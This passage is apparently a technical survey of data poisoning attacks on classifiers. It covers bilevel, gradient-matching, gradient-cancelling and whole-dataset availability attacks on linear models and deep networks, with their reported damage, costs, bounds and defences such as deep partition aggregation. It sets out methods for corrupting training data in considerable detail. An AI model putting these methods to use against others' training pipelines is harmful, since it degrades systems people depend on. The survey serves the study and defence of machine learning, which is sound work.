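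Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to IMDB's many features, most of which are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Irrelevant features enlarge the region where the attacker can place points but don't move the classes further apart. Suppose one useful feature separates two class means by 2 units, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A typical clean point then lies about 2 units from its class mean if there are three irrelevant features, and about 10 units away if there are 99. A defender who wants to keep most of the clean data must therefore allow points five times as far from the mean in the second case. The attacker can use that whole distance in whichever direction does the most harm, and limiting distance along the line between the means restricts only one direction.

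This argument applies to irrelevant features, and adding useful ones could have the opposite effect. Dogfish has 2.6 times as many features as MNIST and resisted the attacks about as well. The defence also made a large difference on the same MNIST digits, with the same number of pixels. When the defender had to estimate the class means from the poisoned data, 30% poisoning raised the error to 40%, although the digits were still safe at 5% poisoning or less.

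The same experiments show that a poor search can make a model look safer than it is. Under the oracle defence, gradient ascent on the test loss did less damage than the attack that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated. They suspected that gradient ascent had become stuck at local optima.

### Why some data sets resist attack

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, compared how poisoning affects different data sets when no defence is used. They ran four attacks with 3% poisoning: influence, KKT, min-max and the model-targeted attack from 2020. The four attacks usually did similar damage to the same data set, but the damage varied widely between data sets. The table gives the largest increase in a linear SVM's error, in percentage points.

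| Data | Features (*d*) | Increase in error | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 784 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 784 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 784 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 2,048 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | about 5,100 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

In this table, the damage rises with the number of features, but the data sets also differ in almost every other respect. The three MNIST pairs have the same number of pixels, but the attacks did almost three times as much damage on 4 vs. 9 as on 1 vs. 7.

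Suya and colleagues explain the differences with the two ratios in the last columns. They reduce each example to one number, its dot product with the weights of a cleanly trained model. The separation is the distance between the two classes' averages of this number, and the spread is its standard deviation within a class. The permitted range is the difference between the highest and lowest values it could take for a poisoning point. Data sets with well-separated classes, little spread and a narrow permitted range resist poisoning best.

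The error after the best possible attack also has a proven upper limit, which is the average clean loss plus a penalty. For an SVM, the penalty is the ratio of poisoning points to clean examples, multiplied by one plus the permitted range. With 3% poisoning and a range of 10, the penalty is 0.03 × 11 = 0.33, so the error is at most the clean loss plus 0.33. With a range of 100, the penalty exceeds 1 and the limit is useless.

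The number of features affects this limit only indirectly. For pixels between 0 and 1, the permitted range is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the weight vector has length 1, this sum can be as large as √*d*, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. More pixels can therefore give the attacker a wider range, but they can also move the classes further apart. In the test with enlarged digits, quadrupling the number of pixels would change neither the separation nor the permitted range.

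Poisoning can cause severe damage even when the data have only one feature. Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack on a one-feature classifier with two equally large classes that follow bell curves with the same spread. The attacker places all her points at the two ends of the permitted interval. If the interval is wide enough for the number of points she controls, training reverses the classifier's direction, and a clean error of 2% rises to 98%.

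Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from real data is mostly correlational. But they also report preliminary experiments on MNIST 1s and 7s in which gradually changing one factor, with the other fixed, gradually changed the model's vulnerability. When they added the two outlier defences to Enron, which left the number of features unchanged, the ratio of separation to permitted range rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error after the attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%.

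### Features and training examples

The number of training examples probably also matters. In the runs Biggio and colleagues showed, adding one poisoning image to 100 digits raised the error to 15–20%, although a later study found that the average attack had to poison at least 4–6% of the training data to reach that error. Suya and colleagues criticise tests on such small samples. Their strongest attack on 1s and 7s raised the error by only 2.4 percentage points with 3% poisoning. Both experiments used 784-pixel images. When a model has far more parameters than training examples, the clean data leave many directions in parameter space undetermined, so a few poisoning points can have a large influence.

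*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) comes closer to isolating this effect. The experiment varies the size of a linear classifier for MNIST and for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, while each image keeps its 784 pixels. It multiplies each image by a set of random vectors and applies a smooth S-shaped function to the results, which gives the classifier one feature per vector in place of the pixels. The classifier has ten parameters per feature, one for each class.

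The defender trains the classifier by gradient descent and uses a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values when averaging gradients. As the number of new features grows, the validation loss falls and then rises, and large classifiers do very poorly even with at most 1% poisoning. However, the attacker sends harmful gradients instead of poisoned images, and she may be able to send gradients that no real image would produce. The result is evidence that larger models can be easier to damage, but it does not show how the number of pixels in a poisoning image affects the attack.

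## Do the savings carry over to deep networks and larger images?

Most of the targets so far have been linear classifiers or small networks. Modern image classifiers are deep networks that start from random parameters and train on tens of thousands of photographs or more. The savings in gradient computation carry over to these networks, and researchers have optimised more than a hundred million pixel values against networks with millions of parameters. Poisoning tends to do less damage to deep networks, however, and the amount depends mainly on whether the attacker wants to change one prediction or thousands, and on how much of the training set she controls.

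### More parameters, more randomness, more clean data

ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network common in CIFAR-10 experiments, has about 11 million parameters, or 3,600 for every value in a CIFAR-10 image. Its Hessian would fill about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Unrolling avoids the Hessian, but a full training run on CIFAR-10 can take 80,000 steps, and storing the parameters after each step would take about 7 terabytes. Larger photographs would only slow down each pass through the network, without changing either storage figure.

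Training is also non-convex, so the result depends on the starting parameters and the order of the images, both of which the victim draws at random. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoned images optimised against a single network overfitted to its parameters and failed against newly initialised networks.

A large clean dataset also makes poisoning harder, because one image among 50,000 contributes only 0.002% of the training loss. Adding poisoning points in proportion to the data does not fully make up for this. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu kept the poisoned share at 3% and varied the size of the training set for MNIST 1s and 7s. Both Biggio and colleagues' SVM attack and back-gradient optimisation did less damage as the training set grew.

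### Two training steps, averaged over many networks

MetaPoison is a targeted, clean-label attack. The attacker changes about 1% of the training images to make the network misclassify one chosen photograph, for example a parrot as a dog. Earlier clean-label attacks altered a training image until a pretrained network gave it almost the same features as the target photograph. They worked when the victim fine-tuned that network but failed when the victim trained a new one from scratch.

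Huang and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem but differentiated through only two training steps. To keep the images from overfitting to one network, they averaged the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. Between image updates, they trained each network for another pass over the data and restarted any that had reached the last stage from new random parameters.

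Two steps cannot capture the effect of a whole training run. In the line-fitting example, three steps from a poor start even gave a gradient with the wrong sign. MetaPoison optimises the poisoning images only so that, whenever one turns up in training, the next two steps bring the network closer to the attacker's goal. With 500 poisoning images and 200 passes over the data, the victim's network receives 100,000 such pushes. Huang and colleagues also argue against longer unrolling because numerical errors grow with every step and an exact gradient for one random start fits that start too closely.

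Making 500 poisoning images for CIFAR-10, with 1.5 million pixel values in total, took about six hours on one graphics card, or 43 seconds per image. The bilevel attack on logistic regression that Cinà and colleagues timed took 225 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, although its target had only 3,073 parameters. The two attacks have different goals and ran on different hardware, so the comparison is loose. Still, a much larger model was not slower to attack when the attacker updated all the images together and avoided inverting matrices.

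Huang and colleagues report that their poisoned images worked on networks trained from scratch with settings the attacker did not know, including models from Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's data.

### Matching a gradient on ImageNet

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches’ Brew*, removed the unrolling and most of the networks. If the attacker could put the target photograph into the training set with the wrong label, training would do the rest. She cannot, but she can make other images produce a similar training gradient. With *x*<sub>t</sub> for the target photograph and *y*<sub>a</sub> for the label she wants, she minimises

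$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_w \ell(x_t, y_a),\; \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(x_i, y_i)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the poisoning images with their correct labels. The parameters *w* come from one network trained on clean data and stay fixed.

This is closely related to unrolling a single training step. A small step along the poisoning images' gradient lowers the attacker's loss in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, and the cosine is that dot product divided by the gradients' lengths. The calculation therefore keeps the product with *G*<sup>⊤</sup> from the hypergradient and drops the inverse Hessian. It also uses only the poisoning images and the target, so an attacker who has a trained network does not need the rest of the training set.

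Geiping and colleagues estimate that their attack takes roughly one pass over the training data after the initial training, compared with about 8,900 passes for MetaPoison. Caching and parallel computation can lower MetaPoison's figure, but the saving was large enough to make an attack on ImageNet feasible. They compromised ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, by changing 0.1% of the ImageNet training images, with no pixel value moving by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, those roughly 1,300 photographs contain about 190 million values, some 4,000 times as many as in the largest MNIST attack of 2017.

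The attacker still has to allow for randomness in the victim's training. Geiping and colleagues randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the images during the optimisation, as victims commonly do, and kept the best of several restarts. They did not average over networks on ImageNet because that requires extra training. They assumed that the attacker knows the design of the victim's network but not its starting parameters.

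### One prediction or thousands

Both attacks have an easier goal than raising the overall error. A deep network is flexible enough to misclassify one parrot and get nearly everything else right, so the attacker's goal hardly conflicts with the clean data. A successful attack on one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. In an availability attack, which aims to raise the overall error, the poisoning images have to outweigh clean examples of every class.

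When Lu, Kamath and Yu gave MetaPoison the harder goal of lowering overall accuracy, 3% poisoning reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 93%. The solver computed gradients as well as it had for the original task. Researchers are still discussing how reliable such attacks are even at that original task, for example in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025).

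### Total gradients on full data sets

Lu, Kamath and Yu returned to the implicit formula in their own availability attack. Their total-gradient method computes *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇<sub>w</sub>*V* by conjugate gradient, updates the attack once, trains the victim's model for 20 more steps, and repeats the cycle without restarting training. A generator takes a real image and its label and returns a poisoned version of the image, leaving the label unchanged. One update to the generator's weights therefore changes every poisoning image.

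They used the full MNIST training set and kept 30% of it for validation, whereas the 2017 experiments had used 1,000 images. The table gives the accuracy lost at 3% poisoning, in percentage points, and the running time of each attack.

| Target on MNIST | Random-style label flips | Back-gradient | Time | Total gradient | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 1.52 | 2.53 | 27 h | 2.79 | 1.1 h |
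| Fully connected network | 0.05 | 0.37 | 239 h | 1.50 | 15 h |
| Convolutional network | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2,153 h | 1.11 | 75 h |

All three targets receive images with 784 pixels, but switching from logistic regression to the convolutional network multiplied the running time by 80 for back-gradient optimisation and by 68 for the total-gradient attack, while the damage fell. The 2,153 hours (about 90 days) come largely from making the poisoning points one after another. The generator avoids that repetition, and its running time does not grow with the number of poisoning images.

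The total-gradient attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though CIFAR-10 has almost four times as many values per image. It lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.3 points and that of a ResNet-18 by 5.5 points. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours with the data split over eight graphics cards. Lu, Kamath and Yu conclude that MNIST is harder to poison, which fits the earlier finding that well-separated classes are harder to attack.

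Several shortcuts that work on linear models failed on these networks. Poisoning images made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, a quarter of the damage that a direct attack did. Images made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 points, more than images made for logistic regression itself. Koh and colleagues' method of finding decoy parameters by training on flipped labels also failed. Even with as many flipped examples as clean ones, the networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy, so the method gave the attacker no harmful parameters to aim for.

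The amount of optimisation also mattered, even with the number of pixels unchanged. When the researchers omitted retraining during the attack, the fully connected network lost 0.02 points instead of 1.50. When they took 20 attack updates for every training step, it lost 1.71 points, but this took about ten times as much computation.

### Cancelling the gradient of the clean data

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a better source of targets. They changed the trained network's parameters directly, by a limited amount, until its accuracy collapsed. A real attacker couldn't overwrite the victim's parameters like this, but she can use the changed parameters as a target. Their gradient-cancelling attack then searches for poisoning images whose training gradient at those parameters cancels that of the clean data. It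 extends the KKT attack to networks and, like that attack, needs no retraining during the search.

The approach also gives a limit that no optimiser can beat. Take logistic regression with two classes, a target *w̃*, and let *g* be the average gradient of the clean data at *w̃*. For training to stop there, the gradients must sum to zero, so their dot products with *w̃* must too. If the target model gives a poisoning point the score *t*, positive when it agrees with the point's label, that point contributes −*t*/(1 + *e*<sup>*t*</sup>). This is never below −0.278, whatever the image. Hence

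$$\frac{q}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde w^{\top} g}{0.278} \;\approx\; 3.6\,\tilde w^{\top} g .$$

If *w̃*<sup>⊤</sup>*g* is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 36 poisoning points for every 100 clean examples. This bound does not include the number of pixels, and it holds even if pixels may take any value. For networks, similar conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient.

The convolutional network's target on MNIST had a threshold of 0.98, meaning that the attacker would need nearly as many poisoning images as clean ones to reach it. The attacker cannot reach it with 3% poisoning, but aiming for it still did more damage than earlier attacks. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points at 3% poisoning. Gradient matching is the method of *Witches' Brew*, adapted to availability attacks.

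| Data and target | Clean accuracy | Total gradient | Gradient matching | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.0% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

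The gradient-cancelling figures for MNIST overstate what an attacker could do with valid images, because the optimiser could push pixels outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the images to the range of the clean data, the losses fell to 11.3, 3.3 and 5.9 points. The attacker also knows the clean training data and the design of the network.

TinyImageNet's images usually have 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as CIFAR-10's, and the attack reduced the accuracy of the two networks by about the same number of points. This gives no sign that larger images protect a network, although the tasks and networks also differ. However, the threshold became a less exact guide as the number of features grew, and Lu and colleagues believe the main reason is that their attack converges less easily in higher dimensions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not isolate it, since the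 data sets they compared (one with two features, one with ten, and MNIST digits) differ in other ways too.

The choice of target also had a large effect. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it less confident, and training can reach the halved classifier with fewer poisoning points. With halved targets, the unclipped attack at 3% poisoning lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 44 percentage points instead of 23, and the convolutional network's by 12 instead of 9.6.

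### Changing every training image

Attackers who control the whole training set get much stronger results while optimising far more variables. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) changed each pixel value in every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale and left the labels correct. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 6% of clean test images correctly, less than random guessing would. On ImageNet, a version of the attack that pushes the images in each class towards one specific other class lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 67% to 1.5%.

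The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 contain 154 million pixel values, and those in ImageNet contain roughly 190 billion at the usual resolution. The optimisation is still simple, because Fowl and colleagues replaced the bilevel problem. They trained one network on clean data, fixed it, and changed each training image to raise the network's loss on that image. Because the network is fixed, changing one image does not affect the loss on any other, so the CIFAR-10 problem splits into 50,000 separate problems of 3,072 variables each. At 250 steps per image, the attack takes about as much computation as 250 passes over the data, which is comparable with an ordinary training run.

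The simplified objective works even though it ignores retraining, because the altered images contain features that a network associates with another class. A photograph labelled "hen" that the fixed network classifies as an ostrich trains the next network to associate ostrich features with hens. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the altered images with the classes that the fixed network assigned to them. Networks trained on the relabelled data did almost as well as networks trained on clean images.

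The lack of clean data to offset what the network learns from the altered images matters more than the number of variables. Lu, Kamath and Yu measured a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the altered share of the training data rose. They tested both a simplified version of their own attack, without the bilevel objective, and error-minimising noise, an earlier method that makes images too easy to learn from.

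| Altered share of training data | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error-minimising noise | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 19.9% |
| Simplified total-gradient attack | 95.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 16.7% |

At 80% poisoning, the attacker already controls most of the variables, yet accuracy stays near 86%. Fowl and colleagues likewise found that partial poisoning did no more harm than removing the altered images would have. When Lu, Kamath and Yu injected images with error-minimising noise at 3% poisoning, the ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points, compared with 5.5 for their bilevel attack. An attack that ruins a fully altered data set can therefore do almost no damage when the attacker can add only a few images.

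An attacker who controls all the examples of a class may not need the rest of the data set. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Researchers in this area often aim to protect personal data, and they often call the altered images unlearnable examples.

Much recent work on availability attacks continues in this direction, and some of it uses simpler surrogates. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviews attacks that replace the network with a kernel method, which approximates the training of very wide networks. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) presents another availability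 attack.

### What a failed attack says about a network

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks may resist poisoning better than simpler models. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) described their attacks on neural networks as ineffective, reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

Later attacks on a convolutional network for MNIST show how much such a judgement depends on the optimiser. At 3% poisoning, back-gradient optimisation lowered the network's accuracy by 0.09 points, the total-gradient attack by 1.1, gradient matching by 2.0, and gradient cancelling with clipped pixels by 5.9. A defender who tested only back-gradient optimisation would have concluded that the network was safe. Lu and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as "under-optimized".

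Gradient cancelling harmed the convolutional network more than the fully connected one, whereas the total-gradient attack did the opposite. In 2022, Lu, Kamath and Yu had taken the total-gradient result as a sign that convolutional networks are more robust.

Some of the resistance may still be real. Both networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression under each of these attacks on MNIST, and the threshold shows that some harmful parameters cannot be reached at small poisoning shares. But the threshold, like Suya and colleagues' lower bound, applies to only one target at a time, and the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy that the best possible attack would leave.

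### How defenders measure robustness

Defenders therefore try several attacks and, where they can, add a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. Simple filters are a poor test, since removing the 3% of training examples with the highest loss reduced the damage of the total-gradient attack on the convolutional network only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual training gradients, was more effective, reducing the damage of gradient cancelling with clipped pixels from 5.9 to 4.4 points.

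Deep partition aggregation splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a vote. An injected image enters only one part, which guarantees that it can change at most one vote. If 2,000 classifiers vote for "7" and 1,000 for "1", the attacker needs at least 500 poisoning images to overturn the result, however well she optimises their pixels.

With 3,000 parts, each classifier sees at most 20 MNIST images, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. In Lu and colleagues' test, it fell from 99% to 93% for the convolutional design. At 0.8% poisoning, the guarantee covered 50% of the test images, while accuracy under gradient cancelling was about 92%. Accuracy under the worst attack of that size lies between these two figures. The poisoning images had probably been optimised against a single network, so an attack designed against the vote might do more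 damage.

In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues say that existing measures often miss part of poisoning's effect on deep networks, and they call for standard benchmarks. A shared benchmark for targeted attacks already existed when Geiping and colleagues tested their attack, but a search found no benchmark that gives every attack the same computing budget.

Without such a budget, it is hard to tell whether an attack does better because of its method or because it ran longer. On the convolutional network for MNIST, the total-gradient attack did more damage than back-gradient optimisation in a small fraction of the time, so the method itself must be better. On ResNet-18, it beat MetaPoison by 3.5 points but ran for 162 hours, compared with MetaPoison's 108, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time.
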